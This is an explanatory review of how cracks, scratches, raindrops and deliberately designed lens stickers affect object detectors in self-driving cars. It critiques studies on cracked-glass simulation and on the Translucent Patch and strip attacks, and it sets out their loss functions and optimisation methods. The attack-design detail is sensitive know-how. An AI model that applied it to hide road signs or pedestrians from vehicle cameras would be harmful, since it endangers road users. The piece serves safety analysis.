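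Suppose an optimised scratch hides 30 of the 100 cyclists that a detector found in the clean view, a target loss rate of 30%. An unoptimised scratch could also hide some of these cyclists, because any scratch disturbs part of the image. A random-damage control therefore repeats the test with unoptimised scratches of the same kind and size. If these hide 18 cyclists on average, the optimisation accounts for 12 of the 30 misses.

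A further control can show how much of that gain comes from selection alone. If the researchers generate 200 random scratches, pick the one that most impairs detection on one set of images, and find that it hides 27 of the 100 cyclists in the test, then selection explains nine of the 12 additional misses and the optimiser's search adds only three. An attacker would then need patience but little skill, and a defence aimed at the optimiser would miss most of the problem.

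The control has to match the attack in everything except the search. Random scratches that are fainter or shorter than the optimised one would make the optimisation look more effective than it is. If the optimiser could change the scratch's position, the random scratches should be spread over the same area, because finding the right spot is part of the attack. Several random scratches are needed, since a single one may be unusually harmless or harmful.

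Controls can considerably change the interpretation of a result. When Shrestha and colleagues' optimised vehicle decals were compared with an unoptimised decal as a control, optimisation added little to the effect.

Irshad and colleagues report average attack success rates of 91% and 93% on two collections of road signs. They compare these with error rates on undamaged signs and with attacks that use lasers, shadows or reflected light, but give no success rate for random damage of the same strength. The nearest figure comes from a separate test, in which a classifier with ordinary training misclassified 9.9% of real damaged signs. This suggests that searching for an effective damage pattern greatly raises the success rate, but the comparison is loose because the signs were different and their damage may have been milder.

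The search is also large enough that its success rate could exceed 90% even if random damage rarely fools the classifier. With 30 candidates at each of up to 15 steps, the program can try up to 450 damaged versions of one sign. If each had an independent 1% chance of fooling the classifier, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the real candidates are not independent and become more heavily damaged as the search goes on.

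By contrast, Prabhakar and colleagues generated cracks from random impacts and did not search for harmful ones. Their results therefore show what random cracks do, but not what an attacker could achieve. A later study of optimised cracks could use these results as a control.

### The dispute over the word "adversarial"

Prabhakar and colleagues define an adversarial sample as an altered input that a model gets wrong although it got the original right. A view through cracked glass can meet that definition whether or not anyone meant to fool the model.

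This broad use suits safety testing. A cyclist the detector misses is in the same danger whether a stone or an attacker cracked the glass, and investigators may never find out which it was. The broad use also encourages engineers to use attackers' search methods to look for harmful damage before drivers encounter it. There is some evidence that this works. When Irshad and colleagues added signs with adversarial damage to a classifier's training images, its accuracy on real damaged signs rose from 90.1% to 95.4%.

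The case for reserving the word for inputs that someone chose or altered to mislead a model is that average and worst-case harm differ. With the invented figures above, a random crack hides an object 2% of the time, but an attacker who can choose among 200 cracks and reproduce the result can hide it 98% of the time. If a better detector halves the chance for each crack to 1%, the accidental risk also halves, but the attacker's chance only falls to 87%. A carmaker that tested the new detector on random cracks and called it "adversarially robust" would badly overstate its protection against attackers.

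Researchers have made similar mistakes before. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against relatively weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke those defences. Random damage is weaker than any of these attackers because it involves no search. Using "attack" broadly enough to include random damage can also mislead in the other direction, if readers take the failure rate for random cracks as a measure of what an attacker has achieved.

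The narrow use therefore seems better for reporting results. Safety testers lose little by it, since they can search for worst-case damage whatever they call it, as long as they say how they obtained the damage they tested.

### How official texts divide the matter

Vehicle standards separate accidents from attacks by their cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when no component has failed and nobody is attacking the vehicle. These hazards come from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. The standard explicitly includes those of AI-based algorithms.

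ISO (2022) calls the circumstance that sets off such a hazard a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. In the case of the stone chip that hides a cyclist, the chip is the triggering condition and the detector's inability to cope with it is the performance insufficiency. The standard also mentions that the optical properties of the windscreen can affect the safety of a camera. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. A cracked lens could arguably count as a fault in the camera, so damage to the lens and damage to the windscreen in front of it might fall under different standards.

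ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver turning on a motorway function in a city, but its definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations and actions intended to cause harm. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

For attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities, ISO 21448 refers to ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). This standard sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. It uses the term "attack feasibility" for how easily someone could carry out an attack. According to the software company itemis, analysts assign probabilities to random failures but rate deliberate attacks by factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge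 of the system they require. An attack that depends on breaking glass in a chosen pattern would presumably get a low feasibility rating, however harmful the pattern.

Damaged road signs are harder to assign to a standard. ISO 21448 covers the influence of a vehicle's surroundings, including weather and passive infrastructure, so it covers a sign that has rusted naturally. An attacker who puts a crafted pattern on a sign never touches the vehicle, so whether ISO/SAE 21434 applies depends on whether one regards the detector's weakness as a security vulnerability of the vehicle.

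NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance on attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and its examples include stickers on road signs. It excludes design flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", which rules out accidental damage such as a stone chip. But its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misbehave, without mentioning intent, so the taxonomy is inconsistent about whether "adversarial" implies intent.

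Whether damage selected for its effect on a detector counts as an attack depends on the purpose of the selection. A carmaker that searches 200 simulated cracks for the most harmful one is looking for triggering conditions, as ISO 21448 recommends. An attacker who runs the same search to find a crack to use against a detector is preparing what NIST calls an evasion attack, which means altering an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong.

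## Cracked glass in front of the camera

A stone thrown up by a lorry can crack a car's windscreen, the cover over its camera or the outermost lens, and the camera records the road through the crack. Prabhakar and two colleagues at the University of Michigan filmed through real cracks and simulated thousands more to measure how cracks affect object detectors.

### Tests with real broken glass

In an indoor test, Prabhakar and colleagues broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and clamped them in front of a camera facing a single vehicle. They focused some photographs on the glass and others on the vehicle. Even light scratches showed up, and a heavily fractured sheet blurred almost the whole view. The researchers used these photographs to decide what a simulated crack should look like, but reported no detector results for them. Tempered glass breaks into many small pieces, whereas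 the laminated glass of a windscreen holds together around a few cracks, so the indoor patterns probably resemble a shattered camera cover more than a chipped windscreen.

The outdoor video, filmed from a dashboard through the coin-sized windscreen crack, shows a car and a pedestrian crossing the view. YOLOv8 missed the car in most frames, and almost every frame contained a false detection. In one frame it drew two boxes on the same car. It detected the pedestrian only intermittently and sometimes labelled them as a surfboard.

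The crack did not always lower the detector's confidence. YOLOv8 detected a car with a confidence of 0.92 in one image taken through the crack, compared with 0.75 in a clear image. Prabhakar and colleagues link the increase to a clearly defined edge. But the two values come from different images, so the car's position or the light may also have affected the confidence.

The researchers tested only one crack and did not report detection rates for the same scene through undamaged glass, so it is unclear how many of these errors the crack caused.

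### How the simulation draws a crack

Prabhakar and colleagues could not find enough photographs of real broken glass to build a dataset. The closest existing simulator took about 20 hours to produce a high-resolution result, so they wrote their own, which takes about 1.6 seconds. It works in six steps:

1. The program scatters 10,000 random points over a flat sheet and joins neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles. It avoids very thin triangles, which would give the crack unnatural edges.
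2. It picks a random point and direction for the impact. A crack starts if the stress at that point exceeds the strength of the glass.
3. Stress passes to nearby points along the edges of the mesh. A point straight ahead in the direction of the impact receives the full stress. A point at an angle θ to that direction receives the full stress times cos θ, which is half of it at 60 degrees. The crack follows the edge with the highest stress, and the program repeats the calculation from there until the stress falls below a threshold.
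4. The program connects the stressed points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that links all of them without forming a loop. This adds finer branches to the main crack.
5. It renders the crack by treating each segment as a tiny mirror, whose brightness depends on its angle to the light.
6. It blurs the crack to imitate a camera focused on the road, and lays it over a photograph as a translucent pattern.

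The simulation starts from fracture mechanics but simplifies the later steps. For example, it uses a spanning tree to draw plausible branches quickly and does not calculate how glass splits. The researchers give the impact force in unspecified units and do not compare any simulated crack with a real one from a known impact.

The rendering step calculates the light that a crack reflects towards the camera, but not how the broken glass bends the light passing through it. A simulated crack can therefore cover part of a car with a bright or blurred line, but it can't shift the car's outline or produce a second image of the car.

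### Detection scores with cracks laid over photographs

Prabhakar and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated cracks and laid them over images from KITTI and BDD100K, which contain driving scenes, and from COCO. For comparison, they downloaded 65 pictures of real broken glass from a stock-image site and shifted, flipped and cropped them to make 10,000 overlays. They ran a different detector on each dataset: YOLOv8, a detector based on the transformer network PVTv2, and Faster R-CNN. The table shows average precision (AP) from 0 to 100, with a minimum IoU of 0.5.

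| Images and detector | Class | Clean | Real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 58.99 | 50.70 | 57.73 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Truck | 12.39 | 3.59 | 3.76 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.64 | 69.72 | 17.84 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.37 | 70.14 | 56.78 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Truck | 61.97 | 52.83 | 52.02 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.47 | 54.33 | 25.95 |
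| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Vehicles | 2.14 | 1.45 | 1.87 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Food | 35.34 | 28.07 | 30.65 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | Person | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Every score fell except the one for KITTI pedestrians behind real cracks, but the drops varied widely. Simulated cracks lowered the score for cars by about 1 point on KITTI and 24 points on BDD100K. Since each dataset had its own detector, the difference could come from the images or from the detector.

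For the same reason, the table does not show whether the attacks transfer to other models. Prabhakar and colleagues write that assuming no knowledge of the model ensures this, but they would have to run several detectors on the same cracked images to show it.

The simulated cracks also did not reliably reproduce the effect of the real ones in the stock pictures. Their effect was weaker for cars on KITTI, but much stronger for cars and pedestrians on BDD100K.

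### Why the score for pedestrians rose

When Prabhakar and colleagues laid real cracks over the KITTI images, AP for pedestrians rose from 25.64 to 69.72, and from 6.83 to 33.88 at a stricter IoU of 0.75. Such a large change is unlikely to be due to chance. By comparison, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, simulated many kinds of camera failure on KITTI images and found that AP for two-dimensional boxes around cars never rose by more than about 2 points, which they treated as fluctuation.

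Prabhakar and colleagues relate the rise to the windscreen test, where the detector's confidence in the car went up and they thought an edge had helped. But the edges of a crack don't seem to make people easier to detect in general. The same stock pictures lowered the pedestrian score on BDD100K by 12 points, and simulated cracks, which also add edges, lowered it on both collections.

The scoring method may explain the rise better. A crack covers only part of an image, and Prabhakar and colleagues score only the objects inside that part, so adding cracks can change which pedestrians count. Suppose a set of images contains 30 nearby pedestrians, of whom the detector finds 27, and 70 distant ones, of whom it finds seven. Its score is 34%. If cracks then cover only the nearby pedestrians and hide three of the 27, the detector finds 24 out of 30, and its score rises to 80% even though it finds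 fewer pedestrians. A fair comparison would use the same 30 pedestrians both times and show a fall from 90% to 80%.

The researchers compare both real and simulated cracks with a single clean score for each class. The two kinds of crack cover different parts of the images, so the clean score can't be based on exactly the same objects as both cracked scores. It is unclear whether this explains the whole rise, because the researchers don't report how many pedestrians were behind the cracks or how large they were. The target loss rate would avoid this problem because it is measured on the same objects in the clear and damaged views.

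### Doubts about the other scores

Some of the scores on undamaged images are suspiciously low. Faster R-CNN scored 0.035 out of 100 for people in COCO images, where a working model of this type would normally score well above 50. A mismatch between the detector's class numbers and those in the labels could cause this. With a starting score this low, the drop to 0.024 with cracks is not evidence of how cracks affect the detector.

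The KITTI baseline is also weak. YOLOv8 scored 58.99 for cars in clear images, while the six older detectors that Ceccarelli and Secci tested scored between 86 and 90, even though their detections had to meet a higher IoU threshold of 0.7. The two studies used different images and may have counted different objects. Still, YOLOv8's low score on clear images makes it a poor basis for estimating how much cracks would harm a well-trained detector.

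The 10,000 real overlays have limited variety because they come from only 65 pictures. Shifting or flipping a picture moves the crack but does not create a new one, so a few unusual pictures could strongly affect the result. Photographers who sell pictures of broken glass may also prefer spectacular damage to the small chips that drivers usually get.

The scores are averages over thousands of random cracks, so they don't show how much harm the worst crack did. The drops in score on BDD100K are reasonable evidence that a translucent crack pattern can impair a detector that otherwise works well, but not that someone could hide a chosen object by cracking the glass.

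### How closely the simulated cracks match real ones

To test whether their simulated cracks resembled real ones, Prabhakar and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (K-L) divergence. It measures how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum runs over all possible values i. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers report a divergence of 0.36 between simulated and real crack patterns. For comparison, they report a divergence of 2.434 between KITTI's street scenes and photographs of cats.

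This comparison is a weak test, because almost any two sets of crack pictures should be more alike than pictures of streets and pictures of cats. The 0.36 is also hard to interpret, because the study does not specify which property of the images the distributions describe. If they describe the brightness of individual pixels, the divergence does not depend on where those pixels are. A crack and a scatter of dots would then have a divergence of zero if they had the same number of pixels at each brightness.

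A low value can also hide a large difference in size. Suppose that bright crack pixels make up 3% of one set of images and 10% of another, and all other pixels are dark. The divergence is

0.03 · ln(0.03/0.10) + 0.97 · ln(0.97/0.90) ≈ 0.04

This is far below 0.36, although the cracks in the second set cover more than three times the area.

Detection scores test more directly than K-L divergence whether simulated cracks can substitute for real ones. On KITTI, real and simulated cracks moved the pedestrian score in opposite directions, so they affected the detector differently despite any similarity measured by K-L divergence.

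### Why a crack near the lens becomes a smear

A road camera focuses on distant objects, so a crack a few centimetres from the lens is badly out of focus. A simple lens model shows how far it spreads. Let A be the diameter of the lens opening, f the focal length and d the distance from the lens to the glass. If the camera focuses at infinity, the sensor sits at a distance f behind the lens. Light from a point on the glass would only come together farther back, at a distance of df/(d − f). When it reaches the sensor, it is therefore still spread over a disc. By similar triangles, the width of that disc is

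blur width = A · f / d

If a camera has a lens opening of 3 mm and a focal length of 6 mm, each point of a crack in glass 20 mm away becomes a blur 3 × 6/20 = 0.9 mm wide on the sensor. With pixels 3 micrometres wide, that blur is 300 pixels wide. If the glass were 60 mm away, the blur would still be 100 pixels wide. A car 10 metres ahead blurs over less than one pixel and looks sharp.

Blurring also makes the crack fainter. Light from each distant point reaches the lens as a bundle 3 mm across, with an area of about 7.1 square millimetres. A crack 0.1 mm wide that runs through the middle of this bundle covers about 0.3 square millimetres, or 4%. Even if the crack blocked all the light that hit it, it would appear as a broad band only about 4% darker than its surroundings. An overlay that draws the same crack as a thin, sharp line gives the detector strong edges that the real camera would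 not record, so errors caused by those edges don't show how the detector would perform on the road.

Real cracks can have stronger effects than this because they deflect light as well as block it. If a loose piece of glass deflects light by one degree, that light lands 6 × tan 1° ≈ 0.1 mm away on the sensor, or about 35 pixels. The sensor records a faint second image of the car next to the first. This could explain why YOLOv8 drew two boxes on one car behind the windscreen crack, although the researchers did not investigate it. A coin-sized crack is also wider than the bundle of light in this example and contains many fractures, whose effects can add up. Damaged glass can spread light from bright lamps into streaks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines this effect in scratched lenses.

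Prabhakar and colleagues blur their cracks because the glass is out of focus, but they do not derive the blur width from a particular lens and distance. The right width varies greatly, as the example's widths of 100 and 300 pixels show. The stock pictures may need even more correction, since people who photograph broken glass usually focus on the glass.

*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) compared plain disc-shaped blur with the shapes that imperfect lenses produce, such as the comet-like smear called coma. The performance of image classifiers varied strongly with the shape of the blur. A crack simulation with the correct blur width but the wrong shape could therefore still give inaccurate results for a real camera.

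### Distortion from an undamaged windscreen

Even an uncracked windscreen affects the image, because it is curved and varies slightly in thickness, so it acts as a weak extra lens. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, simulated this effect on two networks. One was a public segmentation model trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded by cameras on a car's roof, where no windscreen was in front of them. The other, from the Volkswagen software company CARIAD, performed several tasks at once, including detecting vehicles and road signs.

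Three numbers described the distortion, one for defocus and two for astigmatism, which blurs lines in some directions more than in others. Defocus did the most harm. As the distortion increased, the segmentation model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so the model became increasingly overconfident. If the same happened in an object detector, more wrong boxes would pass the confidence threshold.

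Wolf and colleagues also found that two measures the car industry uses to specify windscreens did not reliably predict how well the networks performed. These are refractive power, which describes how strongly the glass acts as a lens, and the contrast that remains at a single level of detail. The Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a point of light with the peak behind a perfect lens, was a better predictor. A windscreen that meets existing requirements might therefore still impair a network. The researchers cite an earlier study in which windscreen distortion reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign classification by up to ten percent.

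A crack test should compare the cracked windscreen with the same windscreen before it cracked, or at least with an undamaged one of the same type. If the baseline were a camera on the roof, distortion from the whole windscreen would be counted as an effect of the crack. Overlays on KITTI images add a crack but leave out the distortion from the windscreen.

Windscreen optics can also change during a car's life. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) lists ageing, heating and stone chips among the causes, and uses a description of the current distortion to correct a network's confidence scores. This correction should work best for smooth distortion. A crack changes the light abruptly from one spot to the next, which a few numbers for the whole lens can't capture.

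### Broken lenses among other camera failures

Ceccarelli and Secci catalogued the ways a vehicle camera can fail. For each part, they noted what could go wrong, what would cause it and how the image would change. A lens can break, fog up, collect dirt or lose focus, for example, while an image sensor can develop dead pixels. The processor that turns the raw signal into a picture can stop removing noise or colour fringes. They count a lens as broken if any of the camera's inner or outer lenses is scratched or cracked, for instance by jolts or flying gravel.

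They then simulated 130 versions of these failures on KITTI images and ran six detectors on them. For the broken lens, they used 16 stock pictures of scratches. The table shows AP for cars, rounded to whole points.

| Detector | Clear view | Average of 16 patterns | Worst of 16 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| SqueezeDet | 86 | 83 | 69 |
| SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 87 | 72 |
| ResNet50 | 88 | 82 | 60 |
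| DSGN, two cameras | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Disp R-CNN, two cameras | 90 | 89 | 81 |

Most scratches had little effect on the detectors, but the worst pattern lowered the scores of single-camera detectors by 17 to 28 points, roughly five to nine times the average loss. Each of those scores comes from 480 images, so the large loss was not a fluke of one view. Someone who could choose from as few as 16 scratch patterns might therefore do far more harm than a random scratch would. However, the worst pattern may simply show heavier damage than the others.

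The damage affected the two detectors that use a pair of cameras less. Ceccarelli and Secci damaged only one camera of each pair, so the other still had a clear view. They did not test a crack that affects both cameras.

Scratches also did much less harm than some image-processing faults, which no observer could find by inspecting the glass. When the researchers simulated strong colour fringes combined with blur, FastBox's score fell from 87 to below 1.

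In a driving simulator, by contrast, a broken lens was among the five most harmful of 17 camera failures, along with a completely black image, strong blur, noise and condensation. Ceccarelli and Secci tested a driving program that plans its path from a single camera, running it 150 times with clear images and 150 times with each failure. The program collided four times in the runs with clear images. The test used only one broken-lens picture and small images of 384 by 160 pixels. The program also has to work out where the road goes, so an image in which a detector can still find cars may not be good enough for steering.

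Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to this kind of test in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and the lidar may compensate for a damaged camera. Some of the accidents might also have happened without the camera failure. Tian and colleagues therefore ran the same scenarios with and without sensor faults on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that uses both sensors. The faults included a lens cracked by gravel. They still found safety violations caused by sensor faults, and reproduced more than 60% of these violations in physical experiments. That figure covers all the camera and lidar faults they tested, not only cracked lenses.

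In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) applied the crack simulator from Michigan to visual SLAM rather than object detection. In visual SLAM, a robot or vehicle works out its position from camera images while it builds a map. They added a local blur around the cracks and tested four levels of severity on an indoor recording. The position error of one system, ORB-SLAM3, stayed at 1 cm with the lightest crack but rose to 8 cm at the next level and 17 cm at the highest. MASt3R-SLAM's error rose from about 2 cm to 9 cm. DROID-SLAM's error hardly changed, but it was already 11 cm without a crack.

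These results suggest that damage can have little effect up to a certain severity and then cause large errors. Hefny and colleagues give the severity in newtons, but the original simulator was not calibrated against real impacts, so these values do not show how hard a stone would have to hit. They also generated only one random crack for each test sequence, so the crack's position may explain part of the difference between severity levels.

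*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults, with 94 routines that simulate faults in cameras, lidar and radar, each at four levels of severity. Possenti and colleagues class physical damage to a sensor, such as a damaged lens, as a hardware fault under ISO 26262, and interference from the surroundings, such as rain, under ISO 21448. They show examples of the altered images but did not measure how detectors respond to them.

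## Stickers, raindrops and dirt on the lens

Someone who puts a sticker on a lens can choose the position and colour of every mark on it, unlike the path of a crack. If the marks are few and faint, most of the picture stays usable. The main experiments with such stickers, from 2019 to 2023, tested attacks on image classifiers or detectors that newer models have since replaced, so their scores are mostly of historical interest.

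### What a dot on the lens does to the picture

A dot on the lens, like a crack in the windscreen, is so far out of focus that the camera records it as a soft, translucent patch. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) compared printed dots of different sizes and found that, below a certain size, a smaller dot made the patch more transparent but no smaller.

An attacker therefore can't draw fine lines on a lens, only tint or dim broad areas of the picture.

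Li and colleagues model each dot as an overlay whose opacity fades smoothly from the centre. The dot pulls colours towards its own and weakens contrast. Suppose a grey dot with a value of 0.5 and an opacity of 40% covers two neighbouring pixels, a bright one with a value of 0.8 and a dark one with a value of 0.2. The bright pixel becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the dark one 0.32, so the difference shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36. A person can still see the edge, but a detector gets a weaker signal. The model assumes good light, so at night a real dot would probably look darker than predicted.

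### The camera sticker of 2019

Li and colleagues used a white-box attack on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They wanted the classifier to label every object of one class as a chosen wrong class, for example all keyboards as computer mice.

To keep the search within what a camera can record, they photographed a scene with and without each of 50 printed dots. They fitted the size, opacity and softness of their simulated dots to these photographs and then kept those values fixed. The search could change only each dot's position and its colour, chosen from ten options. It placed one dot at a time, trying all 20,250 combinations of colour and point on a 45 by 45 grid and keeping the best. When further rounds brought no gain, they used gradients to fine-tune the positions. A sticker with six dots has only 18 free values, two coordinates and a colour for each dot.

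In a digital test on standard photographs, six simulated dots reduced the share of keyboards the classifier recognised from 85% to 48%, and it labelled 36% as mice. Li and colleagues then put printed stickers on a real camera and filmed objects from various angles and distances. In five videos of 1,000 frames each, the classifier recognised the object in 19% to 33% of frames and gave the attacker's chosen label in 43% to 61%. The stickers may have worked better than the simulated dots because each video showed a single object, while the photographs showed many different ones.

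Li and colleagues included no control with random dots in their videos and give no recognition rates for the same objects without a sticker. They argue that random disturbances can make a classifier fail but would not keep producing the attacker's chosen answer. This is convincing for a street sign that the classifier labelled a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames, but it does not show how many of the other errors any six dots would have caused. Unoptimised dots evidently caused some errors, because Li and colleagues chose their ten colours by how often a single, randomly placed dot made a ResNet fail.

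### How the Translucent Patch works

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, made the first lens sticker aimed at object detectors. The sticker was meant to make YOLOv5 miss every stop sign but still detect cars, people and other objects.

The pattern consists of soft-edged ovals, eight of them in the main experiment. Zolfi and colleagues blend it with the scene in the same way as Li and colleagues, but use a different formula for the opacity of each oval:

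α(d) = α_max · (1 − s · d^β)

Here d rises from 0 at the centre of the oval to 1 at its edge, α_max is the opacity at the centre, s sets how far the opacity has dropped at the edge, and β sets how abruptly it drops. The researchers chose α_max, s and β by hand to imitate a printed spot. The optimiser controls eight numbers for each oval (two for position, one for radius, two for slant and three for colour), which gives the whole pattern 64 free values. These all vary continuously, so the optimiser can use gradients to adjust them together.

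It adjusts them to minimise a loss, a number that falls as the pattern gets closer to the attacker's aims:

L = w₁ · L_target + w₂ · L_IoU + w₃ · L_others + w₄ · L_print

The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1, and the first is by far the largest.

L_target is the detector's confidence in the stop sign. YOLOv5 calculates it as the objectness score times the probability of the class "stop sign". If both are 0.9, the confidence is 0.81. If the pattern lowers both to 0.6, the confidence drops to 0.36, below the 0.4 threshold Zolfi and colleagues used. In early trials, minimising either score alone did not work well enough.

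L_IoU is the overlap between the predicted box and the sign's true box. Reducing it pushes the predicted box off the sign, so a detector that still reports a stop sign may report it in the wrong place.

L_others limits the pattern's effect on the remaining classes. It averages the change that the pattern causes in the detector's confidence for each other class in the image. Suppose one pattern lowers the confidence for a stop sign to 0.30 but also lowers the confidence for a car from 0.80 to 0.40. A second pattern leaves the sign at 0.35 and the car at 0.75. With invented weights of 0.8 for the sign and 0.2 for the car, the losses are 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32 and 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29. The optimiser selects the second pattern because its loss is lower, although it hides the sign slightly less well.

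L_print is the usual penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

The pattern can work on many stop signs because it is a universal perturbation. Zolfi and colleagues trained and validated it on about 1,250 street images, with signs of different sizes in different places. Stop signs are probably also an easy target because they share one shape and colour, and they usually stand at the side of the road, so broad ovals can cover the part of the picture where they tend to appear. The study did not test how much each of these features contributes.

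Colour alone can cause recognition errors. Before testing their pattern, Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With cyan film, the car identified a red traffic light as green, and with red film it failed to detect a stop sign. Because the film was plain, this test shows only that the car's software was sensitive to tinted light.

### What the Translucent Patch achieved

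Zolfi and colleagues first added the pattern digitally to about 500 images from a separate collection of US road signs. They had optimised it against YOLOv5 and also tested it on two other detectors. The table shows average precision (AP) on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Stop signs, clean | Stop signs, with pattern | Other classes, clean | Other classes, with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
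| YOLOv5 | 95.2 | 52.7 | 100 | 82.7 |
| YOLOv2 | 81.5 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 54.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.3 | 54.5 | 78.3 | 70.4 |

YOLOv5 scores 100 for the other classes because Zolfi and colleagues used its own detections as the correct answers. The pattern lowered the stop-sign score by 42 points on YOLOv5 and 40 points on Faster R-CNN. Broad patches of colour may transfer better than fine textures because they remove information that any detector needs. But Zolfi and colleagues give no scores for random ovals on the other two detectors, so ovals of any kind might have caused much of the loss.

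Making the pattern more opaque caused YOLOv5 to miss more stop signs, but it also worsened detection of the other classes. At a maximum opacity of 10%, the detector scored 94 for stop signs and 98 for the other classes. These scores fell to 52 and 82 at 50%, and to 37 and 70 at 90%. Adding ovals had a similar effect. The stop-sign score was 91 with three ovals, 53 with ten and 48 with fifteen. The last drop was smaller, perhaps because the ovals started to overlap.

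For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern on transparent film, put the film on a webcam lens and filmed a computer screen playing driving videos. They also tested random ovals and plain coloured films. The table shows YOLOv5's target loss rate with each film.

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
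| Red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random ovals alone hid a fifth of the stop signs, so optimisation accounts for only about half of the misses. The optimised pattern also impaired detection of other objects, but only by two percentage points more than random ovals did.

The control may not match the attack exactly. Zolfi and colleagues write that they randomised the position, colour and slant of the ovals but do not mention their size, so the optimised ovals may have been larger. They also give only one figure for random ovals, which does not show how much worse an unlucky arrangement could be.

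The 42.3% loss in the physical test is the share of signs missed, although the paper describes it as a decrease in average precision, like the 42.5-point drop in the digital test. The similar figures therefore do not show that the pattern kept its full strength when printed. Filming a screen also leaves out low sun and oncoming headlights, which can change how a mark on the lens looks.

In most scenes, YOLOv5 detected the stop sign, but only very late. A car travelling at 50 km/h has 1.4 seconds to react if the sign is first detected at 20 metres, compared with 4.3 seconds at 60 metres. A loss rate averaged over all frames does not show this delay.

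### A single strip across the view

*Adversarial Camera Patch* (Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues, 2023) replaces the ovals with one translucent strip that crosses the picture from edge to edge. Seven numbers describe the strip: the two points where it meets the edges, its width, its opacity and three values for its colour. The attack is black-box, using only the classes and confidence scores that the detector outputs.

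Particle swarm optimisation searches for the best strip. It starts with a set of random strips, called particles, and tests each one on the detector. Every particle i has a list of settings θᵢ and a velocity vᵢ, which determines how its settings change in the next round:

vᵢ ← ω · vᵢ + c₁r₁ · (pᵢ − θᵢ) + c₂r₂ · (g − θᵢ)

θᵢ ← θᵢ + vᵢ

The first part keeps the particle moving in its current direction. The other two pull it towards pᵢ, the best settings it has found so far, and g, the best that any particle has found. The constants ω, c₁, c₂, r₁ and r₂ set the strength of these effects. For example, a strip at the left of the picture moves right in the next round if its own best position and the swarm's are both further right. The best strip is the one that most reduces the detector's confidence, and the search stops as soon as the detector misses or misreads the sign.

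In the digital test, Tiliwalidi and colleagues attacked a YOLOv5 model that they had trained on Chinese road signs. A faint strip 10% as wide as the picture succeeded on 94% of the signs after an average of 82 queries. This task is much easier than Zolfi and colleagues' because the search could fit a new strip to each image. As with the 200 simulated cracks, so many attempts make a success likely even if a random strip rarely hides a sign.

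With strips half as wide as the picture and 50% opacity, the search succeeded on every sign and needed fewer than five queries on average. There was no control with random strips, but the search must often have succeeded with one of its first strips, which were random.

Tiliwalidi and colleagues also put strips on a real phone lens. Indoors, they filmed two printed signs at a time from 4.6 to 8.8 metres away. The attack succeeded in 78% of frames with two identical speed limit signs and in 96% with two different signs. Outdoors, they filmed real signs from 4 to 12 metres away at three angles. Success rates ranged from 56% to 100% across the 27 combinations of distance and angle. The paper gives the overall outdoor rate as 88.31% in some places and 83.31% in another. The lower figure seems more likely, since the plain average of the 27 rates is 84%.

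These rates are far higher than those of the Translucent Patch, and Tiliwalidi and colleagues present this as evidence of a stronger attack. But the earlier figures come from different experiments. Li and colleagues attacked a classifier, and Zolfi and colleagues counted only missed signs, while Tiliwalidi and colleagues also counted signs assigned to the wrong class. Their detector for Chinese signs may also have been unusually easy to fool. Narrow strips with an opacity of 50% succeeded in 99% of cases on that detector, but in only 34% and 44% of cases on two detectors trained on COCO.

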